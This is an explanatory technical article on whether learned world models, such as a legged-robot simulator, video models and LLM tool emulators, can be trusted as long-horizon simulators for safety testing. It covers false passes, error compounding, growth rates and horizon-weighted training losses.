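# Can learned world models be trusted as long-horizon simulators in AI safety testing?

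## What is a learned simulator, and what would make a safety test inside it valid?

A learned simulator, which much of the literature calls a world model, is a trained model that predicts what an environment will do next, given its recent history and an agent's action. It learns to do this from recordings, whereas a conventional simulator uses equations and rules that engineers write. Developers use learned simulators to train robots and software agents, to plan, and to test. In a test, they let an agent act inside the model and look for harm before giving it access to a real machine or account. Such a test is cheap and hurts nobody. Whether its result holds outside the model depends on what the tester wants to conclude from it and over how long a run.

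### A robot that may or may not fall

An engineer might use a learned simulator to test whether the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, will fall under a program meant to make it walk, without running the program on the robot itself. She loads 32 recorded moments of the robot's motion into the simulator. The program then chooses a command, the simulator predicts the robot's next posture, and that prediction goes back to the program. This repeats 100 times, which covers two seconds because the robot takes 50 commands a second. The program passes if the simulator predicts no fall.

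The simulator in this example exists. It is the Robotic World Model, and Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt it from the published code and trained walking programs inside three of the rebuilt copies. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. Singh then ran the same programs in a separate physics model of the robot, where they fell in all 80 episodes. The learned simulators had been accurate on recordings kept out of their training. (Nothing in the audit ran on a physical robot, and the recordings themselves came from a conventional simulator.)

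A few terms help explain how both results can be true. The *state* of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. The ANYmal simulator represents the state with 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rate of turn, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the angle, speed and torque of each of 12 joints. An *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives through sensors or a screen, and it can omit something important. This simulator has no camera or terrain input, so it cannot represent a kerb. An *action* here is a set of 12 target joint positions. The *policy* is the rule or trained model the agent uses to choose its actions, here the walking program.

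If $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action, the simulator is a probability distribution fitted to data, $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$, which gives the chance of each next observation given all the observations and actions so far. When a developer checks one step at a time, every input observation is a recorded one. In a *rollout*, the model's own prediction replaces the recorded observation as an input to the next step, so a small error can grow. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, since the last real observation. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a predictor, which learns single steps, from a simulator, which chains them into long runs that respond to actions and still obey the laws of the domain.

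In an *open-loop* rollout, the actions come from a recording that also contains what happened next, so the simulator's error can be measured. In a *closed-loop* rollout, the policy picks each action from what the simulator has just produced. The policy may soon reach states that no recording covers, where there is nothing to compare the prediction against. The ANYmal simulators' accuracy figures come from open-loop rollouts, but the test for falls is closed loop. For the policies that failed, the simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than for the original developers' policy.

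Singh's second model of the robot uses an older kind of simulator, a physics engine called MuJoCo, which computes motion from the laws of mechanics. Singh specified a trunk and 12 hinges with a total mass of 57.03 kg, simple shapes for the legs and feet, and a few constants such as a friction coefficient of 0.6. Anyone can read and dispute these assumptions. MuJoCo applies the same rules for gravity and floor contact even when the robot tips further than any robot in the recordings. The learned model has about 1.4 million fitted weights and no such rules, so it extrapolates outside its recordings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes this as a difference in assurance, because a physics simulator's validity assumptions can be stated explicitly, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how far they generalise.

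The hand-written engine can still be inaccurate. When Singh replayed recorded commands in MuJoCo, the simulated robot's error after 100 steps was 1.04, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of no change.

### Three families

The ANYmal simulator belongs to the family of body-state models, which track a few dozen physical quantities and draw no pictures.

Action-conditioned video models predict what a robot's cameras will see. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one that the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind made by training Veo 2, a text-to-video model, further on robot recordings. The model takes a current image and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates the frames that should follow for four cameras at once. A policy that controls two robot arms uses the generated frames to choose its next movements, and this loop runs for eight seconds.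 The simulator is attractive for safety testing because a tester can edit the first image to add a hazard, such as broken glass, and see how the policy responds without putting the hazard near a real robot.

In the third family, a language model writes the replies of software tools. An early example is ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), which is described in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). When the agent under test calls a tool, GPT-4 writes the tool's reply, and no tool runs. ToolEmu covered 311 tools in 36 toolkits, and a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. *EnvSimBench* (2026) defines environment simulation ability as predicting how an action changes the environment and what feedback the agent receives, given the current state and the logic that implements the action. The state may be a set of files or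 a database, and the observation is text, but the loop is the same as the robot's.

### Four things a tester might claim

Whether the ANYmal simulator is valid depends on what it is used for. Wang and colleagues treat evaluation as the assessment of a specified claim, such as the claim that a driving model's forecasts of pedestrian positions are calibrated over three seconds on held-out urban routes. Evidence can settle that claim, but the same evidence does not show whether the car's planner keeps clear of pedestrians or how often a deployed car would hit one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular system configuration, range of tasks, environment and body of evidence, and does not assume that the claim still holds after a material change in any of them.

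Roughly four kinds of claim matter for a safety test, and the table lists them from easiest to hardest to establish. $H$ is the horizon, $\hat s_t$ and $s_t$ are the simulated and real states, $P_\pi$ is the distribution of real trajectories when policy $\pi$ acts, $Q_\pi$ is the simulator's version of that distribution, $J$ and $\hat J$ are the real and simulated success rates, and $E$ is a harmful event.

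| Claim | In symbols | For the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| This trajectory is right | $\hat s_t \approx s_t$ up to step $H$ | Under these recorded commands, the simulated joints follow the real ones for two seconds |
| The distribution of trajectories is right | $Q_\pi \approx P_\pi$ | Over many runs, simulated gaits vary as real gaits do |
| The ranking of policies is right | $\hat J(\pi_1) > \hat J(\pi_2)$ exactly when $J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2)$ | The policy that walks better in the simulator walks better on the floor |
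| The rate of a rare harmful event is right | $Q_\pi(E) \approx P_\pi(E)$ when both are small | Falls per thousand hours agree |

A learned simulator's central forecast can be useful even when the simulator is badly wrong about how much a robot's motion can vary. After 100 steps, the released version of the Robotic World Model had half the error of a forecast that assumed no change (0.40 against 0.80). The model also measures spread by the disagreement among five predictors. If that spread were calibrated, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but Singh found that only 4.6% did. The developers may have trained the model on the recordings used in this test, so it could perform worse on new ones.

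A nearly correct distribution does not guarantee the two claims below it either. Suppose no event's probability in the simulator differs from the real one by more than one percentage point, which would be excellent. The simulator can still rank two policies in the wrong order if their real success rates are 90% and 91.5%, and it can omit a fall that happens once in 10,000 real runs. The distribution also depends on the policy, so agreement with recordings of a steady walker is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for one that lurches.

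A simulator can rank policies correctly and still predict the wrong success rates. The Veo simulator put eight versions of a robot policy in the right order, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing which version to keep, but someone who needs to know how often the robot will drop a glass on a person's foot can't rely on the simulator's predicted rates. Harmful events are also usually much rarer than the ordinary failures in that comparison.

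The table is ordered by difficulty, but passing one level does not imply passing the levels before it. A simulator can reproduce the way a robot walks even if it gets the position of every leg wrong at a given moment. Singh's MuJoCo robot had lost the individual trajectory by two seconds, yet the original developers' policy still walked in the simulator and fell only once in 80 episodes. It had two feet on the ground 79% of the time, against 84% in the recordings, and its error in following the commanded speed was 0.069 metres per second, against 0.072.

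A failure in a simulated test is also easier to verify than a pass. A failure is a claim about a single trajectory, which testers can often try in the real world. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated video, and reproduced examples of it on real robots. Once a real robot has behaved unsafely, the simulator's accuracy hardly matters. A pass can't be verified this way because "this policy is safe" is a claim about a rate, usually a small one, over situations most of which nobody will ever stage.

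### Who decides what counts as a fall

Each of the four claims needs an *evaluation oracle*, which is Wang and colleagues' term for the source used to decide whether a prediction, plan or behaviour is correct or safe. They find a weakness in every candidate. Instruments in the real world observe the physics directly, but they are expensive and give incomplete coverage of rare hazards. A high-fidelity simulator can replay one moment with a different action, but it may have the same omissions as the system under test. Formal rules are open to audit once a designer has translated "safe" into conditions a computer can check, but the verdicts depend heavily on that translation. Human experts can judge context, but they disagree with one another. Learned classifiers and language models used as judges work at any scale, but somebody must measure their errors too. Estimates from logged data can stand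 in for experiments nobody ran, but only under explicit causal assumptions. Wang and colleagues want every benchmark report to name its oracle and state which aspects of reality the oracle fails to represent.

On the ANYmal, the oracle explains much of the false pass. The oracle is a second network inside the learned simulator that predicts when an episode has ended, and a simulated fall counts as one only if this network labels it so. The released recording has 10,000 rows and no falls, so the rebuilt network had no example of a fall to learn from. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history leading up to falls in the physics model, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases. With this oracle, even a perfect forecast of the robot's motion would still have produced a pass most of the time.

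The other two families have their own versions of the problem. In the Veo experiments, people watched the generated videos and marked success or failure, which works as long as the physics in the video is right. But generated video can look convincing even when objects respond wrongly to being touched. For ToolEmu, human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it flagged to be real-world risks and the rest to be false alarms. That check doesn't measure how many real failures the emulation missed, which matters more to anyone relying on a passing result.

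### Validity as something to oversee

In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, an issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight of AI has so far covered the content a system generates and the actions it has authority to take. Learned simulators add a third object of oversight, the validity of the learned environment. An error in that environment affects every system trained in it and every certificate that relies on it. In their example, if the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and will then score well when the same model is used to test the car.

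The car example is hypothetical, but Singh's robot comes close to a measured case, on a small scale. A policy trained in the released model received a simulated reward of 2.07 there and fell in only 10% of physics episodes. The policies that fell in every physics episode had received higher simulated rewards, from 3.79 to 5.13, in their own simulators.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle can often test rare and dangerous situations only in simulation, and that the most useful simulator may be the vendor's. They therefore want independent parties to run the evaluation and set its conditions. They find no existing benchmark adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical deployment, and they would keep rigorous field testing until the methods mature. The brief discloses that the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and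 that its co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, a company that builds world models. The verdict on benchmarks does not obviously serve those interests, though the brief's call for public investment in data and computing might.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a post that builds on the brief, argues that the duty to validate should depend on a system's intended use rather than the type of model. The duty applies when the system's predictions will control machinery, inform a safety decision or support a certificate that other people rely on, and validation must come before that use. Whoever deploys the system should be able to say where the learned environment stops being reliable, what real-world evidence shows that it is reliable up to that point, and who can halt deployment if the evidence proves inadequate.

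This fits the view that validity is a property of a claim, since the intended use determines which claim needs support. Neither Stanford text sets a tolerance or a time span. For the ANYmal, "valid for its intended use" would have to mean roughly that simulated falls occur about as often as real ones over 100 closed-loop steps, under policies that nobody has recorded, as judged by an oracle whose data includes robot falls.

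## Why do small errors grow when a simulator runs on its own predictions?

In a rollout such as the ANYmal's simulated test for falls, every step after the first carries over error from earlier predictions. The simulator's error after two seconds therefore depends on how much new error each step adds and how each step changes the existing error.

### The error recursion

Let $F$ be the real environment's one-step rule and $f$ the simulator's. Both start from the same state and receive the same fixed sequence of actions. After $h$ steps the real state is $s_h$, the simulated state is $\hat s_h$, and the error $e_h$ is the distance between them. One step later the difference is

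$$\hat s_{h+1}-s_{h+1} = f(\hat s_h)-F(s_h) = \big[f(\hat s_h)-f(s_h)\big] + \big[f(s_h)-F(s_h)\big].$$

The term $f(s_h)$, which the equation adds and subtracts, is what the simulator would have predicted from the true state. The right-hand bracket is then the ordinary one-step error, which a developer can measure on recordings. Suppose it never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The left-hand bracket compares two predictions that the same simulator makes from slightly different inputs. Suppose the simulator never widens the gap between two inputs by more than a factor $L$, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. Then

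$$e_{h+1} \le L\,e_h + \varepsilon.$$

Since $e_0 = 0$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step and $\varepsilon(1+L)$ after two. In general

$$e_h \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) use this form of the bound in *Beyond a Single Latent Space* and credit it to a 2018 paper by Asadi and others. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) derive related bounds for environments made of linked parts, such as agents, tools and their dependencies. Error also rises with the horizon in their experiments.

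Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$, in units where 1 is a typical variation in the state. Three simulators with this same one-step error, but different values of $L$, have these bounds:

| $L$ | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 26 |

The three are hard to tell apart at ten steps. When $L$ is above 1, reducing the one-step error also helps less than one might expect. With $L = 1.05$, the bound passes 1.0 at step 37, and making the simulator ten times as accurate at each step delays this to step 81.

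Real errors usually stay below the bound, because it assumes the largest new error and the largest stretch at every step, with each new error pointing the same way as the old ones. If $L = 1$ and the errors point in random, unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total after 100 steps is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$, a tenth of the bound. Errors from a consistent bias, such as always underestimating friction, do not cancel. Errors also stop growing eventually. A knee has a limited range, so its predicted angle can only be so far off, and once the simulated walk no longer tracks the real one, the error levels off at roughly the difference between two random moments of walking. The 26 in the table therefore means that the bound is too loose to rule anything out, not that the error will be that large.

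*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number $L$ with the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each predicted quantity changes when each input quantity changes slightly. For small errors, this turns the bound into an approximate equality. The error after $n$ steps is approximately the latest one-step error plus every earlier one, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all the steps since. The magnitude of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue takes the place of $L$. If it is above 1, errors grow in at least one direction, and if it is 1, they keep their size.

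One study covered 29 learned simulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaotic flow in one dimension. Networks that predict the next state directly tended to have eigenvalues well above 1. Networks that estimate a rate of change, which a numerical integrator turns into a step, had eigenvalues close to 1. Their errors grew roughly linearly at first, as in the table's middle row.

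Errors can grow temporarily even when all eigenvalues are below 1, and *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) identifies this growth as a problem in its own right. Suppose a simulator tracks two numbers and updates them by $x' = 0.9x + 5y$ and $y' = 0.9y$. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every error eventually shrinks toward zero. But an initial error of 1 in $y$ produces an error of about 19 in $x$ by the ninth step, so a ten-step test would end while the error is near its peak.

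Much of the growth comes from the dynamics of the system being simulated. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained one-step networks on a linear system whose eigenvalues they could set. When the system was well within the stable range, the prediction error soon levelled off. The error worsened quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. Across their experiments, the system's dynamics affected long-horizon error more than the kind of network did. This matters for machines that have to balance, such as the cart-and-pole and the quadrotor they also tested, because both operate around an unstable point.

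### Two causes of drift

Amplification would happen even in a simulator that was equally accurate everywhere. But a learned simulator's predictions may also be unlike anything in its training data, and its one-step error tends to rise when it takes such predictions as input. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) call these "fake" inputs, states that cannot occur in the real environment. They describe compounding as the interplay between an imperfect model and the inaccurate inputs it receives after the first step.

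The recursion hides the difference between the two causes. It measures $\varepsilon$ at true states, so any trouble with unfamiliar inputs has to enter through $L$, which must hold at every state the rollout visits. Adding and subtracting $F(\hat s_h)$ instead brings the trouble into view:

$$\hat s_{h+1}-s_{h+1} = \big[f(\hat s_h)-F(\hat s_h)\big] + \big[F(\hat s_h)-F(s_h)\big].$$

The right-hand bracket shows how the real environment amplifies existing error. The left-hand bracket is the simulator's one-step error at the state the rollout has reached. Accuracy on held-out recordings does not limit how large this error can be.

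Asadi and colleagues avoid feeding predicted states back into the model by training a separate function for each horizon. Each function predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions from the original real state. In their bound on the error in a policy's predicted total reward over $H$ steps, the typically larger term then grows as $H-1$ instead of $H(H-1)/2$. For 100 steps, that is 99 instead of 4,950, although a smaller term still grows with the square of the horizon. The method requires training $H$ functions, and they tested its reward predictions only up to eight steps ahead, on three simple control tasks.

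*Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) describes a feedback loop in learned weather models. An error makes the next input less like the training data, so the model makes a larger error on it, and the following input is even less like the training data. The paper shows that a statistical distance between predicted and real weather states rises with the number of steps. This supports the claim that inputs drift away from real weather, but it does not show how much the one-step error rises in response, and amplification of earlier errors would also cause drift on its own.

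A rollout from unfamiliar inputs can stay stable and still be wrong. *Biased Dreams* (2026) compares a body-state model of a simulated running cheetah with a latent model, which compresses its observations into an internal code and predicts that code. From unfamiliar starting states, the body-state model became unstable. The latent model's rollout moved back towards transitions common in its training data, whether or not they were physically right. The comparison is qualitative, and the two models ran in different versions of the task. If the pattern is general, the latent model's failure is more worrying for a safety tester. An unstable rollout is easy to notice, but if a simulated stumble turns back into a normal stride, the tester may wrongly record a pass.

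### The growth rate

To measure amplification by itself, a tester can run two copies of a simulator from almost identical states, give both the same actions, and watch the gap between them. If the gap is $d_0$ at the start and $d_T$ after a time $T$, the *growth rate* is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{d_T}{d_0}.$$

The leading finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures how fast a small difference between two copies of a simulation grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). Singh measured +0.70 per second for the released ANYmal simulator, so a small gap grows about fourfold over the two-second test. This measurement doesn't require a recording of the robot's future states, because it compares the two copies only with each other.

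The growth rate $\lambda$ is an average along a trajectory, whereas $L$ is a worst case. If every step multiplied the gap by 1.05, $\lambda$ would be about 2.4 per second at the ANYmal's 50 steps per second.

The gap between the two rollouts has to stay small during the measurement. Once they have fully separated, the gap stops growing, and a longer run only lowers the average growth rate. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which applies the idea to language models' chains of reasoning, therefore fits only the growth before that point. The usual alternative, Benettin's method, shrinks the gap back to its original size at short intervals and averages the logarithms of the growth in each interval. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) uses a version that works with the Jacobians along a 10,000-step rollout and discards the first 1,000 steps.

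A growth rate is hard to interpret without its time window, because rates measured over short windows can mislead. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) notes that the result can depend considerably on the initial perturbation when the window is short. In *Certified World Models* (2026), one training run gave a spurious rate of 3.7 because of a brief transient.

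The rate at which errors grow, even when measured well, doesn't include the error a simulator makes in a single step. A simulator that predicted the same standing posture from every input would immediately erase any difference between inputs, but its predictions would be useless. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in four visual planning tasks. Its proposed model generally amplified errors less than the comparison model at later steps, but its initial errors were larger, and in a task with a cube it was no more accurate at the end.

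Measured amplification also depends on which states the tester uses. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (Biswas, 2026) compared five kinds of network on chaotic systems. One of them, a recurrent network called an LSTM, damped small disturbances according to its Jacobian at true states, but in rollouts its disturbances grew among the fastest of the five. Biswas's explanation is that the LSTM's large one-step errors carried the rollout to states where the network may amplify differences. If so, unfamiliar inputs caused the amplification, and a check on recorded states would have missed it.

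### When errors ought to grow

A negative growth rate may be a sign of quality when the real system settles down after a disturbance, but not when the real system is chaotic. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states separate exponentially, so even a perfect simulator would have a positive growth rate.

In the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from weather research, a small gap between two trajectories grows exponentially at a rate of 0.907 per unit of time. A gap of one millionth therefore grows to 1 after about 15 units, and making the initial gap a thousand times smaller only extends this to about 23. *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs* (2026) trained simulators on this system whose growth rates came within 0.023 of the true one, averaged over training runs. Their rollouts stayed within a plausible range for 200 *Lyapunov times*, where one Lyapunov time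 is how long a gap takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. These simulators had learned how quickly trajectories separate, though no simulator could follow an individual trajectory for that long from an imperfect start.

A simulator can get the growth rate roughly right and still be unstable. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where the true growth rate is 0.054, the same paper's simulators had average errors between 0.006 and 0.021, but none of their 195 rollouts lasted the full 200 Lyapunov times. These averages also make the simulators look more accurate than they are, because they include only rollouts that lasted long enough to measure.

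Learned simulators can also shrink differences that the real system preserves. On a pendulum that loses no energy, *LeHami* (2026) found that the rollouts of two unconstrained predictors drew steadily closer together, while the true trajectories did not. The paper's own model prevents this, but its rollouts drifted in other ways beyond the eight steps it was trained on.

Ainslie and colleagues found that a simulator's stability can depend on what its network has failed to learn. Their integrator-based simulators used a simple integration step that would have been highly unstable if applied to the exact equations. The learned versions were stable because the networks had smoothed away the finest details of the flow.

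Excessive damping biases a safety test towards passing, because a small stumble that would sometimes become a fall on the real robot dies out in the simulator.

### Are imagined rollouts kinematic?

The recursion adds up the size of errors without distinguishing the kinds of mistake that produced them. For this reason, *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) argues that "compounding error" is too generic a diagnosis. A *kinematic* description of motion consists of positions, velocities and accelerations, while a *dynamic* one includes what produces the motion, such as mass, friction and contact. The paper claims that current world models continue a movement smoothly without representing its causes.

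They tested DreamerV3, a published world model, on a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. Their measure, the imagined kinematic-consistency error, is

$$\text{iKCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\hat x_{t+1}-\text{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat x_t$ is the height and vertical speed of the walker's body, and $\text{kin}$ predicts the next state by assuming that the speed stays the same. A rollout that merely coasted would score zero.

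Schäfer and colleagues then varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. The walking policy's reward in the physics engine fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. To test whether iKCE also changed, they fitted the slope of log iKCE against log friction over 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds. A slope of zero means friction made no difference to iKCE.

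| Friction during training | Slope in the physics engine (95% interval) | Slope in DreamerV3's rollouts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always normal | −0.220 (−0.301 to −0.142) | −0.009 (−0.096 to 0.082) |
| Varied at random | −0.114 (−0.201 to −0.024) | −0.026 (−0.123 to 0.076) |

In two more training runs at normal friction, the model's slopes were also indistinguishable from zero. The model did respond to noise added to the joint positions, so the measure could detect a change. Over 16 steps, friction made no detectable difference even in the physics engine, because slipping takes several footfalls to show.

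The results for normal friction are weak evidence because a model trained on one floor had no chance to learn what friction does. Training on varied friction is the fairer test, but its evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The interval for the physics slope excludes zero and the model's does not, but the difference between the slopes is −0.087, with an interval from −0.211 to 0.049. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish that the model responded less than the physics did. The model also received only five observations, covering an eighth of a second and less than one stride, before running on its own predictions. If those observations don't reveal how slippery the floor is, no simulator could have passed. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving the model more observations or telling it the friction directly.

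The word "kinematic" also fits the results poorly, because DreamerV3's rollouts were further from coasting than the real motion was. They scored about 180 times higher than real physics over 16 steps and about 30 times higher over 64. Schäfer and colleagues accept this and base their diagnosis on the insensitivity to friction. This is suggestive evidence about one model on one task, a limit that Singh also notes. Their broader claim relies on four earlier findings about driving models, none of which came from testing a simulator's rollouts.

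Schäfer and colleagues present this diagnosis and compounding as different layers of the same failure, and the recursion allows for both. A simulator that ignores friction tends to err in the same direction at each step, so its errors accumulate, whereas random errors would partly cancel. On an ordinary floor, each error could be too small for a one-step test to detect. When DreamerV3 was started from observations on increasingly slippery floors, iKCE showed no clear change, even though the policy's reward in the physics engine fell by more than two-thirds.

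## How are prediction errors at different horizons weighted in training?

When a simulator is trained only on single steps, an error that is tiny after one step adds almost nothing to the training loss, even if it ruins the prediction after a hundred. Developers can instead run the simulator on its own predictions during training and penalise its errors at several horizons, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each horizon.

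### The weighted multi-step loss

Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, give the loss in a general form. Let $\hat s_{t+h}$ be the state that the simulator predicts after $h$ applications to its own output, starting from the real state $s_t$ and using the recorded actions. With horizon weights $w_h$ that add up to 1, the loss over $N$ steps is

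$$\mathcal L = \sum_{h=1}^{N} w_h\,\big\|\hat s_{t+h}-s_{t+h}\big\|^2 .$$

One training update works like this:

1. Take a stretch of recording with $N$ actions. Set the loss to zero and make the first real state the current state.
2. Predict the next state from the current state and the recorded action.
3. Square the difference between this prediction and the recorded state, multiply it by the weight for that horizon, and add the result to the loss.
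4. Make the prediction the new current state. From here on, the recorded states serve only as targets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the rollout has $N$ predictions.
6. Calculate how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

Backpropagation, the calculation in step 6, works backwards through the whole chain of predictions. Suppose a simulator has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts each state by multiplying the last one by $\theta$. Starting from a state of 1, its second prediction is $\theta^2$, which changes at a rate of $2\theta$. Half of that rate comes from the second multiplication and half from the first, because changing $\theta$ there also changes the input to the second.

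Teacher forcing replaces step 4 by making the recorded state the new current state. The loss is then an average of separate one-step errors, and the model never trains on inputs that contain its own errors.

Other methods add predicted states to the training data without backpropagating through the chain. Benechehab and colleagues name hallucinated replay and data-as-demonstrator as examples. These methods run the model, take the states it predicts as extra inputs, and pair each one with the real state that came next. The model can learn to recover from its own errors this way. But the training treats a predicted input as fixed data, so in the example above it would use a rate of $\theta$ instead of $2\theta$, and would ignore the effect of the first prediction on the second. (Benechehab and colleagues list teacher forcing among these methods too, although the term usually means training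 on recorded inputs only.)

### Choosing the weights

The table shows six ways to weight a five-step rollout. The reference weights in the fifth row come from a derivation explained below.

| Weighting | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Linear decay | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
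| Exponential decay, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Reference weights, $L = 1.2$ | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Endpoint only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Uniform weights make later steps count more in the loss because errors there tend to be larger. If errors grow as fast as the bound in the previous section allows, with $L = 1.2$, the squared error at step 5 is 55 times that at step 1. Step 5 then makes up 54% of a five-step loss, and step 1 makes up 1%.

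Benechehab and colleagues weighted the error at step $h$ in proportion to $\beta^h$, so that values of $\beta$ below 1 favour early steps, and searched for the best $\beta$. They used eight datasets from three simulated control tasks, with measurement noise of up to 5% of the state's range. For a ten-step loss, the best $\beta$ averaged between 0.46 and 0.55, depending on the noise. At 0.5, the first four steps get 94% of the weight, so the loss has an effective horizon much shorter than ten steps. For a two-step loss at the highest noise level, the best $\beta$ averaged 1.33, which favours the later step.

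On most of the noisy datasets, the weighted loss improved accuracy averaged over 50 steps. Benechehab and colleagues also trained policies in their simulators on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart. But with noisy data, the simulators chosen for their accuracy produced policies no better than the one-step simulator did. Choosing $\beta$ by the policy's reward instead gave $\beta = 0.3$ and a marginal improvement.

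The paper that introduced the Robotic World Model, the simulator of the ANYmal robot, also describes a decay factor for later steps. The released code has no such factor, so it weights all steps equally, as a factor of 1 would. Someone who rebuilds the simulator from the paper with a factor below 1 would therefore train it on a different loss.

Weights can also depend on how reliable each target is. Demirkaya, Stratis and colleagues (2026), in *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models*, work with systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. They estimate the rest from measurements before and after each moment, and train a model to match the estimates. Their one-step loss gives less weight to errors where the estimate is more uncertain.

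### Where LoRe's exponential decay comes from

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed a rule called LoRe, short for Long-Horizon Representation Learning with Weighted Rollout. It starts from the error recursion, in which the error after $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon S_h$, with

$$S_h = 1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}.$$

The loss squares each error, so horizon $h$ can add at most $w_h\,\varepsilon^2 S_h^2$ to it. To make this limit the same at every horizon, the weights must be proportional to the inverse square of the bound:

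$$v_h = \frac{S_h^{-2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j^{-2}} .$$

For $L = 1.2$, the first five values of $S_h$ are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and 7.44. Their inverse squares are 1, 0.207, 0.075, 0.035 and 0.018, which add up to 1.33. Dividing each by that sum gives the reference weights in the table.

When $L$ is above 1 and the horizon is long, $S_h$ is close to $L^h/(L-1)$, so each reference weight is smaller than the one before by a factor of about $L^2$. That is exponential decay, and LoRe therefore uses

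$$w_h = \frac{e^{-\alpha h}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\alpha j}} .$$

Under the long-horizon argument, $\alpha$ would be $2\ln L$, but this is a poor approximation over five steps. With $L = 1.2$, $\alpha$ is 0.36 and the weights are 0.36, 0.25, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08, which are much flatter than the reference weights. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that short rollouts may not reach the exponential range, and they do not fix $\alpha$ at $2\ln L$.

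The bound can't be used to choose $\alpha$ either. For a fixed simulator, raising $\alpha$ never increases the weighted bound, because it moves weight to the early steps, where the bound is smallest. As $\alpha$ grows, the loss approaches the one-step loss that LoRe is meant to replace. The derivation therefore supports weights that fall with the horizon, but how fast they should fall has to be determined by experiment.

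Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each task. For the model that predicts individual steps, it ranges from 0.5 on a navigation task to 0.05 on a task with a cube. At 0.05, the weights are nearly uniform, falling from 0.19 to 0.15 over the six training steps.

Comparing two decay rates also requires converting model steps into time. In the TwoRoom navigation task, one step of this model covers five environment steps, while one step of a second model covers 15. Both use an $\alpha$ of 0.5, so the second model's weights decay a third as fast per environment step.

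### How much the weighting contributes

LoRe is part of the Dual-Latent World Model (Dual-WM), which has two simulators, each with its own internal encoding of the state. One predicts the effects of individual actions, and the other predicts the effects of longer action sequences. A planner uses the second simulator to choose intermediate goals.

Zhao and colleagues tested Dual-WM on five simulated tasks in which the goal lay 100 environment steps ahead in a recording. It reached the goal in 69.5% of attempts on average. The strongest competing methods, chosen separately for each task, averaged 61.4%, excluding methods in which a trained policy suggests actions to the planner. These figures measure the whole system, and much of the gain is unrelated to horizon weights. On TwoRoom, for example, success fell from 93% to 41% when the second simulator used the first one's codes joined end to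 end instead of learning its own.

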